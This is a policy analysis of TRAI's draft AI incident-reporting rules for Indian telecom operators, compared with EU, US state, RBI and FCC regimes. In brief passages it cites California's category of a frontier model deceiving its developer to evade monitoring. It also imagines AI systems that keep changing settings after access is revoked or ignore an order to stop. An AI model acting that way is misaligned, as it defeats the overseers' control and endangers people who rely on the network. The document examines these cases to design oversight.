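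National policy is compatible with this combination. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* favour voluntary measures for reducing risk but accept that sensitive sectors may need additional obligations. They also recommend grading liability by what each party did, how risky the activity was and whether the party took proper care. Since TRAI presents its draft as a way to implement these guidelines, operators can cite the preference for voluntary measures, and TRAI can reply that telecom is clearly a sensitive sector. The emphasis on proper care supports leniency for a company that investigates and reports a failure, but it would be hard to use in defence of one that concealed a failure it knew about.

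### What operators have said

Operators, COAI, equipment suppliers and civil society groups do not appear to have published comments on the draft. Their earlier positions give only some idea of how they might respond to it.

In its response to TRAI's consultation on AI and big data, Reliance Jio's telecom arm, RJIL (2022), asked for an advisory body to help sector regulators get developers of high-risk AI to adopt principles of responsible AI. It suggested that TRAI should consider making recommendations "only upon formation of such advisory body" and after the principles existed. TRAI issued its recommendations in July 2023 without waiting for this.

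Jio would find this argument harder to make now, because the national guidelines supply principles and name bodies that could advise regulators. It could still say that these bodies should first produce a common definition of an AI incident, so that telecom companies do not have to follow one definition for TRAI and another for everyone else. It might also return to its emphasis on developers, since the 2022 submission directed the principles at companies that build high-risk systems, while TRAI's draft makes the operator answerable for a supplier's AI.

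The dispute over spam filters is more recent and probably a better guide. Operators objected to acting on AI flags alone because the systems sometimes mistake legitimate callers for spammers. They also said that differences between their systems would make shared data hard to reconcile, Indian Infrastructure reported. The second objection applies directly to incident reports. If one company's monitoring software detects far more small errors than another's, its incident count will look worse even if its AI is better.

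In February, TRAI kept the duty but did not expressly require operators to block the numbers. It said that unregistered telemarketers accounted for nearly 85% of spam complaints and that warnings to customers were not enough of a deterrent. A similar compromise on AI incidents might keep reports compulsory but delay the penalties for a year.

Operators are also likely to complain about the cost, especially since the draft does not estimate it, as EconoTimes noted. Baburajan expects operators may have to spend more on risk management, internal audits, cyber-security controls and staff training. They might also need to list all the AI they use, which could be a large job for a company that has bought software from many suppliers over many years.

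Reports to TRAI would probably make up a small part of operators' compliance costs. Suppose, hypothetically, that an operator recorded 500 AI incidents a year and spent an average of 40 hours investigating each, for a total of 20,000 hours, or the work of about ten full-time employees. If ten of the incidents were serious and each report took another 100 hours, reporting would add 1,000 hours, or half an employee's work. If these proportions are realistic, operators would save more by persuading TRAI to accept lighter investigations of minor incidents than by persuading it to require fewer reports of serious ones.

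The fixed costs would be hardest on small companies. A tower company with two AI systems would need a policy, a committee and databases, much as Airtel would, but would have far less revenue to pay for them. TRAI could let such companies share a committee or use a standard database. It should also publish a cost estimate before it turns the guidelines into a regulation, because the call-drop case showed that the Supreme Court will examine whether TRAI took the industry's objections seriously.

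## How the draft compares with AI incident rules elsewhere

Most AI incident laws abroad put the main duty on the companies that develop or supply AI. The EU makes the supplier of an AI system report serious incidents, and several US states have focused on the developers of the most powerful models. TRAI would instead put the duty on the companies that use AI in one industry, and an operator that objected to the cost of reporting could point to this difference.

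A supplier knows how its model works and may see the same fault at ten customers, but it may not know how many people lost service. The operator has that information but may not be able to explain the fault. TRAI also has a practical reason to start with operators, since it already regulates them and has little power over foreign software companies. Ideally, each company would have to tell the other what it knows, and the EU comes closest to requiring that.

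### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by risk and reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the company that uses it. An operator that built its own high-risk system would be both. An operator that bought one and substantially modified it would, in effect, also be both, because the Act then treats the operator as the provider.

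Under the EU AI Act, the provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where it happened (European Commission, *Article 73*). The Act recognises four kinds of serious incident. The tests in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025).

| Kind of serious incident | How the draft guidance interprets it | Latest date for the report |
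| --- | --- | --- |
| Death or serious harm to health | Harm to health includes life-threatening injury, a stay in hospital and temporary impairment of a bodily function | 10 days for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious if, for example, it threatens lives or disrupts social and economic activity; irreversible if, for example, a vital site would take years to replace | 2 days |
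| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Only significant interference with rights on a large scale | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | Property that can no longer serve its purpose; for the environment, the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage | 15 days |

The limit falls to two days if a serious incident is also a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. Providers also have two days to report a serious infrastructure failure, but ten to report a death. This may be because an infrastructure failure can spread, while it can take time to connect a death with an AI system.

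All these periods are outer limits that run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. For most incidents, the provider must report immediately once it has established that the AI system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system was the cause. An investigation can therefore bring the report forward but cannot delay it past the limit. If the facts are still unclear, the provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later. TRAI could copy this use of outer limits to stop an operator from gaining time by investigating slowly.

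The Commission's draft guidance defines causation broadly. An AI system counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. Indirect causes also count, such as a system that misreads a medical image and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. But the Commission would exclude incidents that result from unexpected errors by the system's users. The energy-saving controller's supplier might rely on this exclusion and blame the operator's upgrade.

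The deployer must also tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not reply within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. A similar duty to warn the supplier would be a useful addition to TRAI's draft, because only the supplier can fix the fault for everybody else. Press accounts of the draft mention no such duty on operators.

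After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The Commission would consider whether someone had updated the software, changed its configuration or modified the logs. An engineer who woke the sleeping cells and saved the controller's logs would probably leave the evidence intact, but a supplier that overwrote the faulty software might not. TRAI could easily adopt a similar rule, as long as it let operators restore service first.

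The EU sets deadlines for officials as well as companies. A national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident. Press accounts of TRAI's draft mention no similar deadlines for officials.

As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a list of breaches that includes a deployer's failure to pass on news of an incident and a provider's failure to have procedures for reporting. The list does not name Article 73, which contains the duty to report serious incidents, so the fine for failing to report may depend on the penalties that each EU country sets.

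### When AI in a telecom network is high-risk

Most telecom AI would fall outside the EU AI Act's reporting rule. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on the Act that systems outside the regulated categories carry no obligations. When it prepared the original proposal, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would fall outside those categories.

Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Public telecom networks are part of critical digital infrastructure, but "safety component" is harder to interpret. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes it as something that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people's health and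 safety, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. The recital excludes components used only for cyber security.

By that description, an AI system that watches for fire in a telephone exchange would be high-risk, and one that manages traffic or saves energy probably would not. The Act's formal definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers health or safety, which could cover these systems too, because people who lose their signal cannot call an ambulance. But that reading would make nearly everything in a mobile network a safety component, which is hard to reconcile with the recital's narrow examples.

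Other common telecom uses fall outside the category too. A customer-service chatbot mainly has to make clear that it is not a person. Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel already use AI for customer identification and fraud prevention, according to Free Press Journal. Annex III does not cover biometric checks that only confirm a customer is who they claim to be, and it excludes fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring. A system that decided which customers could buy a handset on credit would be more likely to qualify.

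The EU filters incidents by the AI system's risk class before considering how much harm they did. TRAI's draft has no such filter, so a severe failure in a low-risk system could still lead to a report. The drawback is that Indian operators would have to watch for and record failures in every AI system they use, while a European company could do this for only a few.

Even a high-risk telecom system might be exempt from most of Article 73. Under paragraph 9, providers of Annex III systems need to report only breaches of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The Commission's draft guidance applies this to all the sectors in point 2 of Annex III, because they are already subject to laws on the resilience and cyber security of essential services. For telecoms, the important one is the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cyber-security law.

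As a result, if a high-risk AI system in a telecom network failed and somebody died, the provider would apparently not have to report the death under Article 73, though it would still have to report large-scale discrimination by the system. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage and repeatedly cuts off poorer areas because it uses a proxy for household income. In another of its examples, a model delays replacing water pipes in certain neighbourhoods because it uses a variable that correlates with ethnicity.

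In Europe, a high-risk AI system that kept restoring service to poor districts last could be reportable even if no single outage was large. The EU rule therefore covers harms that build up gradually better than a severity scale based on outages does. TRAI could add a similar trigger for systematic unfair treatment, regardless of the size of any one failure.

The draft guidance is inconsistent about the exemption. An earlier passage says that a severe disruption reported under NIS2 should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. That passage would have no effect on telecom networks if providers had to report only breaches of rights. The wording of the law also differs from the guidance. Under paragraph 9, the exemption depends on whether the *provider* has an equivalent reporting duty. A small software company that sells a safety system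 to operators may have no such duty, even though its customers do. On a literal reading, that company would still have to report all four kinds of incident. The Commission promised to explain later how the AI Act's reporting rule fits with other laws.

In the meantime, NIS2 is the main source of reporting duties. The operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month after that notification. The directive's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of services or data, whether or not an attack caused them. In India, by contrast, the cyber-security duties mostly concern attacks, and an accidental failure is reportable mainly if it causes a large outage. A NIS2 report focuses on the service, so the operator would have to give the likely root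 cause but not necessarily describe the AI system's version, data or earlier errors.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the start date

Article 73 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules it depends on. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the change and is dated 8 July. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before Article 73 was due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

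The Omnibus delays the reporting duty in Article 73 indirectly. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Those sections define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them. Although Article 73 is in a different chapter, in practice the delay must cover it too, because a duty to report on high-risk systems can't apply until the Act classifies some systems as high-risk. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the same view in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives 2 December 2027 as the date for incident reporting on Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

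The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). A notice reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* shows that the Commission then planned to develop the guidance during 2026. After the Omnibus had passed, Latvijas Banka still listed both the guidance and the guidelines on which systems are high-risk as drafts.

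TRAI could therefore have a reporting duty in force before the EU does, if it finished its guidelines in the first half of 2027. It would then have no European experience to learn from. Operators could also cite the European timetable to argue for more time. The EU decided that companies needed longer even though its law already set the definition of a serious incident and the reporting deadlines, and TRAI has so far set neither.

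### American laws on frontier developers

The American state laws address a different danger, catastrophe, and are meant to reveal early signs of it. They cover "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

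- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them without authorisation, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

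A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyber attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The developer must report the incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation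 from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents but do not face that penalty.

California's fourth kind of incident is the most useful comparison for TRAI because it is a near miss. The developer must report it for what it reveals about the model, even if nobody is harmed. TRAI could treat some telecom events the same way. For example, an AI system that kept changing network settings after an engineer revoked its access would be worth reporting even if no customer lost signal.

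New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York revised the law after the governor signed it in December 2025, largely to bring it into line with California's. The two laws define a critical safety incident similarly and differ mainly in how quickly developers must report one.

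Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and The Paypers describes it as similar. But California's and New York's similar laws differ by 12 days on a deadline, so the details in Illinois may differ from both. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Similar audits in India could check how operators grade their own incidents.

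An ordinary network outage would meet almost none of the criteria in the Californian definition. Training a model that forecasts mobile traffic takes a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The operator did not develop a frontier model, and its supplier probably did not either. A loss of phone service is not in itself death, injury or $1 billion of property damage. New York's law would also exclude the outage.

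This could become less clear as operators give more work to general-purpose models. Nokia and NVIDIA have introduced a platform on which operators can build AI agents to run network operations, according to EconoTimes. Suppose an operator used a frontier model as such an agent, the model ignored an instruction to stop and switched off a district's cells, and somebody died because an ambulance came too late. The model's developer might have to report a loss of control to California, if the state's law applies to events in India, but it would have no duty under TRAI's draft. The operator would have no duty in California. A shared incident number would not help unless one of them told the other.

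### The proposal for Indian banks

India's financial sector offers a closer parallel. In August 2025, a committee of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) recommended that financial regulators set up a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents. It would cover the banks and other firms they regulate, as well as fintech companies. Like TRAI, the committee would put the duty to report on companies in one industry, under a regulator they already know. The national AI guidelines, which TRAI's draft is meant to implement, also take their seven *sutras* from the committee's report.

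The committee recommended that the regulator be tolerant of companies that report problems in good faith, so that they would do so promptly. Press accounts of TRAI's draft describe a duty to report but no such assurance. Telecom operators could reasonably ask for the same treatment, particularly those with affiliated payments banks, such as Airtel and Jio. It would be awkward if staff at the bank could report a faulty model without much fear but their colleagues at the telecom operator could not.

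The RBI committee also left much open. It attached a sample form and called for "timely" reporting, but did not say within how many hours. Its recommendation binds banks only if a regulator makes it a rule.

### The main rules side by side

| | TRAI's draft | EU, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | RBI committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Telecom operators that use AI | Providers of high-risk AI; deployers must inform them | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Banks, other regulated firms and fintechs |
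| Trigger | Incident of critical or high severity; **criteria undecided** | Four kinds of serious incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Close to California's | AI-related incident |
| Deadline | **Undecided** | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | "Timely" |
| Recipient | TRAI | National market surveillance authority | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Financial regulators |
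| Contents | **Undecided** | Draft template in five sections | Date, reasons, description, internal use | Broadly similar to California's | Sample form |
| Penalty | **None mentioned; legal basis unclear** | National penalties; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for related breaches | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None proposed; tolerance for good-faith reports |
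| Status | Draft of October 2026 | Adopted; applies to Annex III systems from December 2027 | In force | In force from January 2027 | Recommendation of August 2025 |

The EU's template begins with administrative information and data about the system, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*.

The maximum fine California can seek for one missing report is about a thousand times the ₹100,000 that a court could impose for a first offence under the TRAI Act. But the Californian fine applies to events so rare that many developers may never have one to report, while an Indian operator could have several reportable incidents a year.

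### The five-hour outage under each set of rules

In this version of the energy-saving controller case, a supplier provided the controller, nobody had attacked it, and the operator noticed the outage at 8:30 pm on Saturday. TRAI's draft is the only one of these regimes that might require anyone to file an AI incident report in this case.

**Under TRAI's draft**, the operator would send TRAI an AI incident report only if it rated the outage critical or high. Whatever the rating, the operator would have to file a separate report under the existing outage rule. The supplier would not have to file anything.

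**In the EU**, if the same thing happened in 2028, the controller would probably not count as a safety component or as high-risk, because it exists to save electricity, so neither company would report under Article 73. Even if a court took the wider view of safety components, the outage would be reportable only if it was irreversible, and service came back the same evening. The operator would know this well before the two-day limit on Monday night, so it would not need to file a precautionary report either. If the controller was high-risk and investigators found that it had consistently chosen poorer districts to switch off, the supplier might have to report a breach of fundamental rights within 15 days.

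The European operator would probably have to report under NIS2, since a five-hour loss of service to 400,000 people looks like a severe operational disruption. It would have to send an early warning by 8.30 pm on Sunday, a fuller notification by 8.30 pm on Tuesday, and then a final report within a month. The national cyber-security authority would learn about the outage sooner than an AI regulator would have under Article 73, but it might not learn that the controller had switched single busy cells into sleep mode three times in the weeks before.

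**In California and New York**, nobody would have to report the incident, even if the lack of a signal caused a death, because no frontier model was involved.

The RBI committee's proposal would not apply to a telecom operator. A bank whose customers could not receive one-time passwords that evening would have a service problem, but its own AI would have worked properly. If a bank's fraud model had blocked 400,000 accounts for five hours, the proposal would cover the incident, and the bank could send a preliminary explanation before it understood the cause.

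None of these jurisdictions would clearly require the supplier to warn its other customers. If it had sold version 3.2 of the controller to operators in India, France and California, each could suffer the same outage in turn. TRAI cannot require much of a foreign supplier directly, but it could adopt the EU's 24-hour notice and make the Indian operator tell the supplier what had happened.

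## What TRAI could do with the reports

A report can help other networks only if TRAI acts on it, and press accounts of the draft mention no step after filing. Business Standard's *Trai proposes AI governance framework, accountability rules for telcos* (2026) quotes the reporting clause, under which critical and high incidents "shall be informed to TRAI in a prescribed format, manner and timeframe". Unless the full text goes further, TRAI would decide what to do with the reports.

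| Step | In press accounts of the draft | What TRAI could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing | Required for critical and high incidents | Set the format and the deadline |
| Acknowledgement | Not mentioned | Send a receipt with an incident number |
| Follow-up questions | Not mentioned | Use its existing power to request information |
| Comparison with other reports | Not mentioned | Search by supplier, product, version and symptom |
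| Warning to other operators | Not mentioned | Send a short alert and correct it as facts emerge |
| Changes to rules | Not mentioned | Revise the severity criteria and the checks before use |
| Publication | Not mentioned | Publish statistics and accounts of the worst cases |

Acknowledging a report is the easiest step, and TRAI could use its reply to tell the operator whether anyone else had reported a similar fault. The operator would then get information in return for reporting. Agarwal and Nene list free riding, in which some companies benefit from shared information and contribute none, as one barrier to reporting. They suggest offering companies anonymised findings from across the industry as an incentive.

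Follow-up questions matter most when the first report has little detail. In the energy-saving controller case, the operator knew on the first day that the controller had switched off the cells but not why. If an official had asked what else had changed in the network that month, the engineers might have looked at the base-station upgrade sooner.

### One supplier, several networks

Pooled reports are valuable mainly because operators buy from the same companies, such as Nokia and Ericsson. Agarwal and Nene call the market "vendor-dominated" and warn that weaknesses in AI-based equipment could cause large outages in many places. They compare this risk to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which did not involve AI but disrupted airports around the world.

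A similar failure occurred in telecoms in December 2018, when an expired certificate in Ericsson's software disrupted mobile service for O2's customers in Britain and SoftBank's in Japan on the same day. This was not an AI fault either, but several operators could just as easily run the same faulty AI model.

Suppose three Indian operators had bought version 3.2 of the energy controller, and each had the same three low-rated incidents before any serious outage. Each operator could easily blame its three incidents on local faults. Anyone who saw all nine, on the same version and soon after the same kind of upgrade, would suspect the software.

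But TRAI would not see the low-severity incidents, because under the draft they stay in the operators' own databases. It would hear about the fault only after one operator had a serious outage, and might not recognise a pattern until a second operator had one too. This is a weakness in a reporting rule based on severity, since the best early warnings are often minor incidents.

TRAI could get round this by sending every operator a short query after the first serious report, asking whether they use the product and have recorded any busy cells going to sleep. Operators should have the answers, because they would have to record every incident, as EconoTimes reports. TRAI would then benefit from the records of minor incidents without having to receive thousands of them.

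TRAI would need to word the query carefully, because a first-day report may name the wrong software version, as the sample report on the controller did. If TRAI passed the mistake on, operators running the faulty version might think they were safe. An early alert should therefore describe the symptom and mark the version as provisional. TRAI would also have to correct any mistake promptly, because a supplier could lose business over it.

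Operators could warn each other directly. They already share spam data within hours under TRAI's February direction, according to Indian Infrastructure. But they might worry about competition law if they shared incident reports, and Agarwal and Nene list it among the legal barriers to sharing. An alert from the regulator would largely avoid that problem.

Pooling reports helps more when outages happen at different times. If a fault caused a serious outage at each of four operators about once every two years, at unrelated times, a single operator would wait about two years for its second case, while TRAI would see one about every six months. If the fault hit every network at once, as the expired certificate did, TRAI couldn't use the first outage to warn the other operators in time. Pooled reports would then help only with finding the cause and with repairs.

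Counting reports by supplier can mislead, too. A company that supplies 60% of the AI traffic managers in India should appear in about 60% of the incidents involving them, even if its product is no worse than anyone else's. To tell whether a product is bad or just widely used, TRAI would need to know how many networks use it, and how heavily. Operators could report this once a year from the lists of AI systems they would need for their risk classes.

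### The proposed national database

TRAI would not receive reports from other industries, which may use the same models as telecom operators. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommend a national, federated system for reporting AI incidents, to track harms and inform oversight. In a federated system, separate bodies keep their own records but can search or combine them. The action plan lists a working national database, with "localised reporting and feedback loops", as a medium-term goal, but the official summary gives no date.

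Under the *Guidelines*, sector regulators, including TRAI, would keep their enforcement powers even with a national database. The *Guidelines* also advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes", which is a good reason to reuse the reports TRAI receives rather than ask operators to file again.

CeRAI, the research centre at IIT Madras, published a more detailed design in a discussion paper in October 2025. Geetha Raju and Balaraman Ravindran based the paper on expert interviews and existing research. They propose an independent ombudsman to supervise a central database that can query regional and sectoral ones. Each incident would go through six stages: identification, reporting, assessment, publication and notification, response, and resolution. The system would produce a verified note of what happened and a separate record of how those responsible dealt with it.

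CeRAI would use software to search news articles, legal documents and foreign databases for Indian incidents, and would let citizens and companies report voluntarily. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and deployers of high-risk public AI systems, and for organisations that use AI in their daily operations, which clearly include telecom operators. CeRAI also wants AI providers to disclose known risks and incidents in their components. The accounts of TRAI's draft mention no duty on suppliers, and this disclosure would partly make up for that.

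It is less clear who would run the database. CeRAI recommends an independent ombudsman but also mentions India's AI Safety Institute as an option. Agarwal and Nene prefer the TEC or TRAI, because a new body would fragment oversight. They warn that a government department might lack expertise and have conflicts of interest, and that companies might not see a private body as neutral.

TRAI could have its own conflict of interest. If a spam filter wrongly flagged 20,000 numbers and the flags spread to other operators within hours, TRAI's February direction would be part of the explanation, and an outside body could say so more easily than TRAI could. This is a reason to let a national database receive telecom reports even if TRAI analyses them well.

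The connection between the two could be fairly simple:

1. TRAI receives a serious incident report, gives it a number and checks it for obvious errors.
2. TRAI removes personal data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.
3. It sends the rest to the national database in a standard format, under the same number.
4. It updates that record when the operator's investigation ends.
5. The national body tells TRAI about similar failures in other industries.

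Without the shared number, CeRAI's software might find 40 news articles about one outage and count it more than once. Operators would gain the most from the last step. If a bank and a phone company had bought the same chatbot from one supplier, and it began making up refund rules at the bank, the phone company could check its own version before customers complained.

This arrangement would leave out moderate and low incidents. To cover them, operators could send TRAI quarterly totals by type of system and cause, or the national body could query the operators' databases through TRAI. The second method suits a federated design but would work only if the operators used compatible fields, which the TEC's standard could provide. According to Digital Watch, the TEC planned to apply its reporting standard to telecom and digital infrastructure first and extend it to other sectors later.

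### Does mandatory reporting produce learning?

Agarwal and Nene argue that incident reporting can improve safety, and point to aviation, cyber security and fire safety, where organisations document incidents to stop them from recurring. They do not measure how much safer reporting has made those fields. Telecom regulators in the United States and the EU have collected outage reports for many years, and their experience is a closer test of whether reporting would help in telecom.

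US phone companies report outages to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) through its Network Outage Reporting System. They must generally report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes (users multiplied by minutes lost). Mobile operators notify the FCC within two hours of discovering such an outage, then send a first report within three days and a final one within 30 days. The controller's outage affected 400,000 people for 300 minutes, or 120 million user-minutes, which is more than 130 times the threshold.

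The same calculation for the blocked callers gives 57.6 million user-minutes, which is also far above the threshold, although the FCC might not treat a spam filter's mistake as an outage. A measure that multiplies people by time would suit TRAI's severity scale better than words like "regional", because it would count a long loss of service as serious even when few people were affected.

The FCC extended mandatory reporting to mobile operators in 2004, after a voluntary trial in which participation was incomplete and the reports were often poor. This is decent evidence that mandatory reporting produces more information than voluntary reporting, but it doesn't show that anyone learns from that information.

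In the EU, operators report significant incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA publishes combined figures without naming the companies. Its report on 2021 covers 168 incidents from 26 EU countries and two neighbouring ones. Figures for recent years may differ, particularly since the NIS2 Directive changed the reporting system in October 2024.

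| Cause of incidents in ENISA's report on 2021 | Share of incidents |
| --- | --- |
| System failures | 59% |
| Human errors | 23% |
| Malicious actions | 8% |
| Natural phenomena | About 10% |

ENISA also found that 22% of the incidents involved a failure at a third party, which can be an electricity company as well as a software supplier. This category overlaps with the causes in the table. An authority that looked only at what operators did would have misunderstood about one incident in five.

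The ranking changes if one counts lost service instead of incidents. Human errors accounted for 91% of the user-hours lost in 2021, largely because of a single very large outage. TRAI would need to publish both measures, because a category with one such outage could look trivial by number of incidents or overwhelming by user-hours lost.

These figures are weak evidence of whether operators learn from incidents. System failures made up 61% of incidents in 2020 and 59% in 2021, too small a difference to show a trend with about 170 incidents each year. A falling share could mean that operators had fixed their equipment or that attacks had become more common. The four causes also don't separate AI from other technology. ENISA would count the controller's failure as a system failure or a human error, so a reader could not tell that a model had made the decision.

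Individual investigations provide better evidence. On 22 February 2024, a faulty configuration change cut off AT&T's mobile network across the United States for at least 12 hours. The FCC found that the outage had blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 attempts to reach emergency services. It also found that AT&T had not followed its own procedures for reviewing and testing the change. Any operator could use that finding to check its own procedures, which it could not do with a table that listed the outage only as a configuration error.

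Investigations have also led to new rules. After a windstorm in June 2012 knocked out emergency call services in several US states, the FCC investigated the failures and in 2013 required the companies that run those services to certify their backup power and the independence of their circuits each year. Mandatory reports can contribute to learning, but most of the work comes afterwards, when someone with the authority to make changes investigates a case. If TRAI had staff for only one task, it would probably teach operators more by studying five serious incidents properly than by filing 200 reports.

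### What reports miss

A legal duty does not guarantee complete reports. The very large outage in ENISA's data for 2021 affected the whole EU, but only three countries reported it. Differences in national law may explain much of this, so it is not evidence that companies were hiding anything. Still, the official total can be far from the real one even when an outage is obvious.

In the United States, AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and Intrado agreed in December 2021 to pay a total of about $6 million to settle FCC investigations into outages of emergency calls. The investigations partly concerned whether companies had promptly told emergency call centres about the failures. Late notice is different from no notice, but large companies with experienced lawyers evidently had trouble meeting even an established duty.

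Neither case shows how many incidents went unreported. More could go unreported under TRAI's draft, because an operator would have to recognise both that service had failed and that AI was involved. TRAI could estimate part of this underreporting by comparing AI reports with its outage reports.

Public AI incident databases include some failures that companies would not report voluntarily. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accept submissions from the public, while the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses machine learning to find cases in the news. According to Agarwal and Nene, many of the submitted cases concern social media or demographic bias, reports come disproportionately from a few individuals and Western newspapers, and developing countries hardly appear.

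| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ENISA's annual figures | Broad causes of large outages, and how much service people lost | Which AI systems failed, or small and gradual harms |
| FCC outage reports | Timing, size and cause of each outage, for officials | A regular public breakdown by cause, since the reports are confidential |
| News-based AI databases | Failures that the public noticed, including unfair treatment | How often AI fails, or what happened inside a network |
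| TRAI's reports under the draft | Serious AI failures, with technical details if the form asks for them | Incidents that operators missed or rated too low |

Trends in news-based data should be read with particular caution. CeRAI reproduces a chart from Stanford's AI Index that shows reported AI incidents rising steeply after 2010, and calls this a drastic increase in incidents. Some of the rise must be real, because companies now use far more AI. But journalists also write far more about it, and the chart doesn't show how much of the rise is due to each. TRAI's figures would have a similar problem in their first few years, when a rising total might only mean that operators were getting better at reporting.

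The news could still help TRAI check on operators. If a local paper reported that hundreds of shopkeepers could not make calls, and no operator had filed a report, TRAI would have good reason to ask the operators about it. CeRAI's plan to combine company reports with news and complaints therefore makes sense, provided the database labels each source and nobody adds up counts from different sources as if they measured the same thing.

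### What to publish and what to keep confidential

The FCC treats outage reports as confidential by default, to protect national security and companies' commercial interests. Since 2022 it has let other federal and state agencies see them under certain conditions. TRAI could publish regular statistics, as ENISA does, along with detailed accounts of the worst failures, as the FCC did for AT&T.

Security is the best reason to delay publication. An attacker could learn from an account of the controller failure that false zeros in the traffic data can switch off a district's network. TRAI should not publish that while other networks still run the faulty version. Once operators have repaired it, the account would be useful to engineers and much less useful to attackers, so a fixed review date would be better than permanent secrecy. Agarwal and Nene list overclassification by governments among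 the barriers to sharing.

Commercial secrets need narrower protection than companies are likely to ask for. A supplier can fairly keep its model's design and customer list private. But other customers need to know that its product put busy cells to sleep when data were missing, and that is not a trade secret in any useful sense.

Agarwal and Nene propose a repository that would hide the reporting company's identity, and CeRAI would add different levels of access for different users. In India, the company would often be easy to identify anyway, because there are only four large mobile operators and anyone in the affected district would know whose customers lost service on that Saturday. TRAI could leave out the date and place, but researchers would then lose the information that links an outage to a software update.

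Anonymity would work better for failures that nobody noticed, such as the blocked numbers or a rural district's slow data. But these are also the cases in which customers most need to know which company was responsible. A delivery driver who lost two days' work because of a spam filter may never learn why his calls failed, and an annual report saying that "one operator" had a filtering error would not help him.

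TRAI could solve most of this without publishing the operator's name. The operator has the list of numbers it blocked, so TRAI could require it to tell those customers directly what happened, when it happened, and how to complain. India's data-protection rules will require similar notices after a leak of personal data. Slow service is harder to deal with because the operator may not be able to identify exactly who was affected, but it could notify everyone in the district.

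Publishing each operator's total number of incidents would probably be a mistake in the first years, because operators that monitored well and rated incidents strictly would look worse. TRAI could begin with figures for the whole industry, broken down by type of system, cause and user-hours lost, and add company names once it had checked that operators rated their incidents in the same way. It could name any operator that had concealed a serious failure straight away.
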